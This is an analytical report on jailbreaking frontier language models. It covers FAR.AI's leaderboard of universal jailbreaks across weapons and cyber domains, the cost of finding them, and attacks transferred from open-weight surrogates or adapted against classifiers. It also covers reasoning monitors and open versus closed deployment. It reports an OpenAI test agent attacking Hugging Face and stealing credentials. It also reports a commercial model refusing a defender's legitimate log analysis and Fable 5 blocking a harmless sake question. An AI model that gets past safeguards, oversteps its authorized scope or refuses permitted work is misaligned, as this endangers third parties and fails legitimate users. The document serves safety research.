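The researchers gathered 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They wrote new versions instead of copying published prompts because they expected providers to have patched their models against the exact wording. They then combined these techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

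The 360 harmful requests include 72 from each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose, and the other half are openly malicious.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests from a domain and continued only if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 others, and finally on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of them. An attack that works on 75 percent of requests would fail the first stage only about 3 percent of the time.

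| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

An attack needed to be universal in just one of the five domains to be included in this table. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

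The zero success rates for attacks on Claude and GPT seem genuine. The automatic scoring missed 24 percent of the answers that human reviewers judged to be jailbroken, so it could have hidden some successes. But reviewers found no jailbroken answers among 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 and Sol also ran at a lower reasoning setting than the other models in the first stage, which should have made them easier to jailbreak.

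Fable 5 may owe part of its result to its wide safety margin. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI recalled asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. FAR.AI's ranking doesn't penalize providers for blocking harmless requests, so a company could rank higher just by blocking more.

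Grok and Gemini also had no universal jailbreaks in biology, despite doing badly everywhere else. Gleave says this is because all the developers started with biology and because harmful biology is easier to separate from legitimate work than harmful chemistry is. The scoring may also have contributed, because it was most likely to overlook a universal jailbreak in biology. It missed a third of the biology answers that reviewers judged to be jailbroken. If these misses were spread evenly across requests, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

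### What the dollar figures mean

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 in total on queries to Grok and $5,000 on queries to Gemini. The average is undefined for a model where it found no universal jailbreaks.

For those models, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost to an attacker who tries one attack after another and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

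expected cost ≈ (price per query) × (queries per attack) × (attacks tried before one works)

Suppose a query costs 5 cents, testing an attack takes 20 queries on average, and one attack in 100 is universal. The expected cost of finding a universal attack is then $0.05 × 20 × 100 = $100. The researchers raise the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, since the attacker then has fewer separate chances.

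If every attack fails, the last factor is unknown, but the number of failures still limits it. When a fraction p of possible attacks are universal, the chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than three in 1,000 possible attacks are universal, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average to find one. In the example above, that would cost at least $333.

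The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that depends on the size of the test, not an estimate of what it costs to break Fable 5 or Sol. If 2,000 attacks had failed, the bound would have been twice as high for the same model. Breaking either model with FAR.AI's techniques could cost far more, or it might be impossible with any combination of them. A different method could also be much cheaper.

Timm and colleagues apply the same formula to each domain:

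| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is based on comparing an average cost, $58, with a cost from the formula, $14,000. Using the formula for both, Fable 5 and Sol still cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok outside biology, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The choice of measure matters more when comparing domains within a single model. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break by average cost, at $24, but the most expensive of its four weak domains by the formula. One possible reason is that many of its cyber jailbreaks were near-copies.

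Both measures include only query fees and leave out the risk that the provider bans the attacker's account. Gleave considers bans weak at present because people can easily get new accounts through resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit, for example $500, before an account can use the latest model. Losing one such deposit would cost several times more than finding a jailbreak for Grok.

### Two closed models that broke cheaply

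Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed too, so keeping the weights private is evidently not enough. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks, or more, in every other domain.

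FAR.AI recommends adding a layer that monitors the model's hidden reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and closed providers can check it without showing it to the user. According to Gleave, a jailbroken model usually still describes in its reasoning the harmful thing it is about to do, even when the prompt and the answer are disguised. If a provider could have only one layer, Gleave would choose monitoring that covers both the reasoning and the answer. As with a private filter, an attacker can't use a surrogate to practice against this monitor.

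Many attacks that worked on one closed model also worked on another. Of the 500 expert-chosen attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Those numbers add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. That is at least half of the attacks that were universal on Gemini. None were universal on Fable 5 or Sol. These two models may respond differently from the other two, or they may be harder to jailbreak by any means. FAR.AI's test can't separate these explanations.

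The test of random combinations of public techniques on Fable 5 can't show how well attacks transfer from open-weight models, because the researchers excluded every method that refines an attack against a particular model, including those that use a model's internals. An attack developed on a well-chosen surrogate might do better or worse on Fable 5 than those combinations.

### Attacks developed on open-weight models

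In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced a podcast interview with Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan. Its summary mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems" but gives no success rates, dates or model names. Fredrikson worked on the 2023 demonstration, so the remark may refer to that work.

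Several studies from 2026 give figures. *JailBound* developed its attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and compared its method with the suffix method from 2023.

| Surrogate | Attack | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | New method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
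| Qwen 2.5 | New method | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | New method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 | New method | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 | New method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 | 2023 suffixes | o4-mini | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 | 2023 suffixes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% |

With the same surrogate and targets, the success rate ranges from about 2 percent to more than 60 percent depending on the attack method. A low rate for the 2023 suffixes is therefore not evidence that a closed model resists transferred attacks in general. The two highest rates may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the closed models only with prompts that had already worked on Qwen3.

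*JailBound*'s attacks also worked on 41 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from a different developer than the surrogate. That is only slightly above the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so whatever safeguards Google had around Gemini did little to stop these attacks. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about half Llama's.

Smaller closed models can be easier targets. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports transfer rates of 70 to 77 percent on models such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 52 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Companies sell these inexpensive models for simple tasks, and an attacker who wants expert help would probably choose a more capable one.

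Attackers can also use open models to write jailbreaks without first testing the jailbreaks on those models. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that prompts written by an 8-billion-parameter open model succeeded on 53 percent of harmful goals on GPT-5, compared with 13 percent for the next best automated method. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), adds that the 53 percent was "over 100 attack attempts." If this means that a goal counted as a success when any of 100 tries worked, a success rate of less than 1 percent per try would be enough to produce the 53 percent.

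Older attacks have become much less effective on newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four methods that build attacks using an open model's internals. On a single try, the 2023 suffix method succeeded 98 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 13 percent on GPT-4o and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4. Claude resisted three of the four methods better than GPT-4o did, but was more vulnerable to the fourth. That method succeeded on Claude 12 percent of the time on a single try and 44 percent with repeated tries, compared with 5 and 9 percent on GPT-4o.

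Altered images still transfer poorly. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed images on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26 percent of requests with the best image and 24 percent with no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was lower with the image (20 percent) than without it (30 percent). The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the Qwen model's small size. The mismatch between separately trained image components that Gupta and colleagues described would also explain it.

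None of these studies tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything newer. Their test requests also cover many kinds of harm, while the strongest classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI focus on weapons and cyberattacks. A 50 percent success rate on general harmful requests is therefore compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks in its five domains.

Gleave's impression is that transfer from open models works "a bit less well" than it used to, because companies' training methods have diverged and it is harder to find an open model similar enough to stand in for a closed one. The decline reported in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* fits this view, but better refusal training or new filters could also have caused it. Only the providers could distinguish these explanations, by running the same attack methods directly on their own models.

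### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The earlier one took about 10 minutes to break and the later one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

The team attacked the earlier model with a public jailbreak it already knew, so part of the 40-fold increase reflects the difference between reusing an old jailbreak and having to find a new one. This is good evidence of progress against reused attacks, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and Davies called the measure "pretty rough."

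| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| The same model, by type of request | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Current models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The middle row helps explain why people post jailbreaks of a new model within hours of a company calling it secure. Both can be right, because the company may have defended thoroughly against harmful biology requests and the jailbreak may concern another subject.

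Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment rather than more intelligent models. In a public red-teaming competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Zico Kolter, another founder of Gray Swan, also said in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* that making a model bigger doesn't by itself make it harder to jailbreak.

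The Institute has seen much less progress on models whose weights attackers can change. FAR.AI's summary of the talk says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but Davies did not give that figure in the talk. By Gleave's 2026 estimates, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a new open-weight model, while a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

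FAR.AI's zeros do not show that a model can withstand every attack. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tried, a finding the UK government repeated when it announced the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Experts succeed where FAR.AI's fixed prompts fail partly because experts can learn from each refusal. In the STACK experiment, for example, an adaptive attack often got past filters that had stopped every standard attack using the same weapons requests. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), an automated adaptive attack got past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for $330 and GPT-5's input classifier for $210, but needed at least 660,000 queries against each.

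Those prices are far below the $14,000 bound for Fable 5 and Sol. The figures are consistent because the bound covers only FAR.AI's fixed combinations, and the adaptive attack targeted earlier systems. But a buyer who takes the leaderboard's figures as what it costs to break each model would badly overestimate the protection. FAR.AI calls the test a floor and says passing it doesn't certify a model as secure.

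Fixed attacks are still worth testing because monitoring is least likely to detect them. When an attacker sends a finished jailbreak only a few times, the provider has to rely mainly on safeguards that work the first time.

After a decade of expecting attackers to keep the advantage, Gleave now thinks defenders can win when the attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating throughout without any monitor noticing. Gleave is less hopeful about dual-use work, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike. Kolter and Fredrikson are more cautious. Fredrikson said that Gray Swan can still make the models it receives from leading companies misbehave, and that its automated system now finds more ways to do this than people do in the same amount of time.

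### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model worse at the task. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described two studies that seem to disagree about how much this happens. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions, which are harmless and easy to grade. When they jailbroke the models, accuracy fell by up to 92 percent. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found almost no loss of capability in some of the newest closed models.

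Gleave thinks the most likely explanation is that more capable models handle the extra demands of a jailbreak better. The loss in performance also depends on the type of attack, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, so an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces performance least.

Judging whether an answer is useful has also become harder because some companies now train models to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing. If asked how to build explosives, such a model might recommend licensed professionals and explain safe handling. A test that only checks for a cooperative opening would count this as a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal, and contained at least half of the harmful items on a checklist for that request.

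The checklists measure how detailed an answer is, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy. They built the checklists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. When Grok or Gemini passed, it had given at least half of the harmful details that an attacker could already have obtained from a downloaded model. The score doesn't show whether it gave anything more.

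## Whether closed deployment keeps its advantage over open weights

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a provider can make a closed model hard to jailbreak with known techniques. Whether that gives closed deployment a lasting advantage over open weights depends on three separate questions:

1. Is a closed model harder to jailbreak than an open-weight one?
2. If it is, does that keep the dangerous capability away from attackers, or can they get it elsewhere?
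3. How long does the protection last?

People often confuse whether a closed model's safeguards work with whether attackers can get help from any model. A high price for a jailbreak doesn't show that attackers go without help, because they may download an open model instead. Similarly, the existence of a capable open model doesn't show that closed safeguards are weak.

### Control that a release gives up

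Much of the case for closed deployment rests on what a provider can still do after launch. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can monitor all the users of an open-weight model, whereas a closed provider can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and ban accounts.

A closed model's developer can also undo a mistake. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of the survey. OpenAI could take down the official copy, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it.

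Retraining matters even more, because it removes the need for a jailbreak. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

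Tests that use only prompts can therefore make an open model look safer than it is. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, ranks models by how well they resist attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra came fifth, 0.03 points behind the closed Claude Opus 5, while Grok 4.5, also closed, came last. F5 Labs concluded that such differences depend on the model rather than the license. That conclusion is fair for attacks that use prompts, but someone who has Nemotron's weights can also attack the model in other ways.

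### Defending against a near-copy

Some parts of this advantage would hold up better than others if attackers had an open model that responded to prompts almost exactly as the closed one does.

| Advantage of closed deployment | Effect of a nearly identical surrogate |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't study how the model responds | Lost, because they can study the surrogate |
| Outsiders can't retrain the model or remove its filters | Kept on the provider's service |
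| Attackers can't practice against private filters | Kept, unless public filters make the same mistakes |
| The provider can detect and ban abusive accounts | Weaker, because the attacker sends fewer failed prompts |
| Updates reach every user at once | Kept, and more important than before |

A provider that relies on refusal training alone is the most exposed to better surrogates. Suppose prompts developed on an ordinary surrogate make the target comply 20 percent of the time, and the provider's filters miss 5 percent of those prompts. The attack succeeds 20 percent of the time without filters and 1 percent of the time with them. If a perfect surrogate raised compliance to 100 percent and the filters missed the same share, both success rates would rise fivefold, to 100 percent without filters and 5 percent with them.

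The example assumes that a closer surrogate doesn't help the attacker get past the filters. That is plausible for a classifier with its own base model and training data, but less so for linear probes, which read the main model's activations, because an attacker with a near-copy of the model could train similar probes on it.

An attacker with a perfect copy of the target model would have no need to attack the target, since the copy would have the same abilities. Transferred attacks are most useful when the surrogate responds to jailbreaks as the target does but is less capable. Distillation could produce such surrogates.

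### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation, developers train a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

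Distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times. It can pass on selected skills, but not everything a leading model can do. It is common around the world and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

In a joint advisory issued on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges. According to the agencies, the companies got around geographic restrictions through "transfer stations", a gray market of proxies that make requests hard to trace.

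Some of the details call for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They also allege that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because Fable 5 was suspended in June, it was available for less than three weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, so Moonshot could have used that data only late in K3's training. Neither point shows that the distillation didn't happen.

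China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

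The two governments had already discussed the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, where Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

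None of these claims is about jailbreaks. The idea that distillation helps attacks transfer is inferred mainly from the finding by Angell and colleagues that training one open model to imitate another made attacks transfer more often. The inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies drew on several American developers' models at once, and the resulting mixture may not closely resemble any of them. Gleave's impression that transfer from open models works a little less well than it used to also counts against the inference.

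A provider could measure the effect by fine-tuning an open model on its closed model's answers, then checking whether jailbreaks developed on the fine-tuned copy transfer to the closed model better than those developed on the original open model. Without such a test, the accusations are better evidence about training costs and competition than about security against jailbreaks.

If companies sent millions of requests through proxies and shared subscriptions, account bans are unlikely to stop an attacker who has a finished jailbreak and needs to send only a few prompts. The agencies recommend that providers share information about suspicious activity, which could help against both distillation and jailbreaks. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but this would mislead legitimate customers suspected by mistake.

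### How far behind the open models are

How much closed safeguards deny to attackers depends on the capability gap between open and closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

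Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using data from the organization METR on how long skilled people need for each task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity and uses an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Source | Basis of the comparison | Estimated lag |
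|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score of the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall score of Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | Average gap on a general capability index | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates depend partly on the date of measurement and the choice of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. Raschka's index was built for comparisons over time, which should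 reduce this problem.

A lag of a few months can mean a sizable difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a model 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Mozilla estimates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

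That extrapolation is shaky because Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open developers would also find it hard to overtake closed models if they depend on distilling them as heavily as the US government believes.

Even if closed developers kept a lead of several months indefinitely, each capability would reach open models a few months after they first released it publicly. From then on, jailbreak defenses on closed models would do little to withhold it. If Anthropic is right that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also do the vulnerability-finding at issue in the dispute over Fable 5, closed-model defenses could already do little to withhold that capability.

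A delay still helps if defenders use it. In six months, a software company can use a closed model to find and fix many flaws before an open model can find them. The delay may also be longer than the published lags, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. But a few months help much less against a biological weapon, because nobody can issue a patch for one.

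### What attackers used in late 2026

Evidence from real attacks suggests that criminals use both open and closed models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used agent frameworks that other people had designed for authorized security testing. These frameworks are software that lets an AI model carry out an attack in many steps. The NCSC blamed the falling cost of attacks largely on these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

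Attackers who run an open model avoid closed providers' safeguards altogether. Those who buy resold access to a closed model avoid identity checks, but the provider's classifiers still screen what they send. The demand for resold access may be a sign that open models don't yet meet every attacker's needs, although some buyers may simply want a cheap service they don't have to run themselves. The NCSC gave no figures for either route.

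The attacks the report described were easy to detect and exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The newest closed model may offer little advantage over an older open one for such attacks, so the report is weak evidence about the most sophisticated attacks, where a six-month lead could matter more.

David Slater of the security company Armadin argues in CyberScoop's July 2026 podcast *A builder’s view of the AI arms race* that export controls and "kill switches" on American models may do little to weaken adversaries while open-weight alternatives exist. In Slater's view, Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM 5.2 had narrowed the gap in intelligence and were more willing to help with offensive hacking.

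The best open models are still hard to run privately because of their size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a single graphics processor can hold in memory. An attacker would probably have to rent servers or use a hosting company. A host can add filters and ban customers much as a closed provider can, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

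### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Open-weight developers can't rely on filters and account bans, but they can try to release a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text, and later attempts to remove it are rarely thorough. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the text before pretraining.

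Casper and colleagues report mixed results from filtering pretraining data. Several teams used it to greatly reduce models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to produce more durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific or technical field than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. In one study, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training but discarded many harmless documents.

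The same study also found that a model that had not learned about biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model with web search might find such material itself. Human experts search more effectively in their own fields than novices do, so a model without this knowledge may be worse at finding the material, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

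Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, so the removal eliminated 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

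The reduction may also be easy to reverse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model shares a base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed hacking material only from that later stage, and the model still has whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, which someone could bring out by fine-tuning. Cybersecurity is hard to filter in any case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

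Other methods train a model to resist later tampering. Their developers often report that a model withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when separate teams have tested such defenses, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can cover several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

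Some models with filtered pretraining data have resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost would be much higher for a model the size of Kimi K3, and a shortage of suitable harmful training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Few developers publish the tests that would settle this. The survey found that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of harmful fine-tuning.

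Developers can also delay the release of the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from late October and published the weights on November 4, which gave it more than a week to watch for unexpected uses while it could still change its plans. A longer trial would give better warning but would delay everyone who wants to run the model themselves.

These methods narrow the difference between open and closed models but don't remove it, because a closed provider can use all of them and add filters and monitoring. Data filtering is particularly useful because, if it works, it leaves less dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak or retraining to bring out, whether or not the weights are public.

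### When guardrails stop the defenders

The case for closed models assumes that their safeguards mostly obstruct attackers. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, disputes this in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), a letter about a July 2026 incident. While testing the hacking ability of one of its systems, OpenAI accidentally let an AI agent attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models. The agent gained access to some datasets and credentials. When Hugging Face tried to analyze logs of the attack with a commercial model, the model refused on safety grounds.

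Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead, which also let it keep the logs and stolen credentials on its own machines. Ng argues that the incident reversed the usual story, since a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help, and an open one did help. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for harming people, but for most purposes would emphasize responsible use, because there is a limit to how safe a tool like a hammer can be made.

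The refusals were false positives that hindered a defender during an emergency. The attack itself is weaker evidence against guardrails because, according to F5 Labs, OpenAI had reduced the model's safety refusals for the test. The incident shows what a capable agent can do with few restrictions, and anyone who downloads an equally capable open model can create the same conditions.

Closed providers can answer the complaint by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5. But a victim that hasn't already been verified may not get access in time. Slater similarly objects that a small circle of well-funded defenders can't protect the hundreds of thousands of organizations outside it. Anyone can use an open model without approval, which helps a ransomware gang as much as a small hospital's security staff.

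Ng also endorses the argument that American companies gain nothing by limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. This is persuasive for tasks that open models already do well, and Anthropic partly accepts it in its rules for Fable 5, under which a request is lower-risk if other available models can fulfill it. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that only the newest closed models can do, and some such tasks probably exist, since cybersecurity tests put open models six to seven months behind.

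Another benefit of openness is easier to accept, which is that the public learns much more about the weaknesses closed providers are trying to defend. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. The experiments by Angell, Ball and Gupta that explain why jailbreaks transfer all needed access to models' internals, which closed providers rarely give to outsiders.

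Researchers can do much of this work on small or older open models, so the benefit doesn't require every developer to publish its best model immediately. But findings from small models may not hold for the large closed ones that matter most. An open model close to the frontier would reduce that uncertainty, but it might also give attackers a better surrogate.
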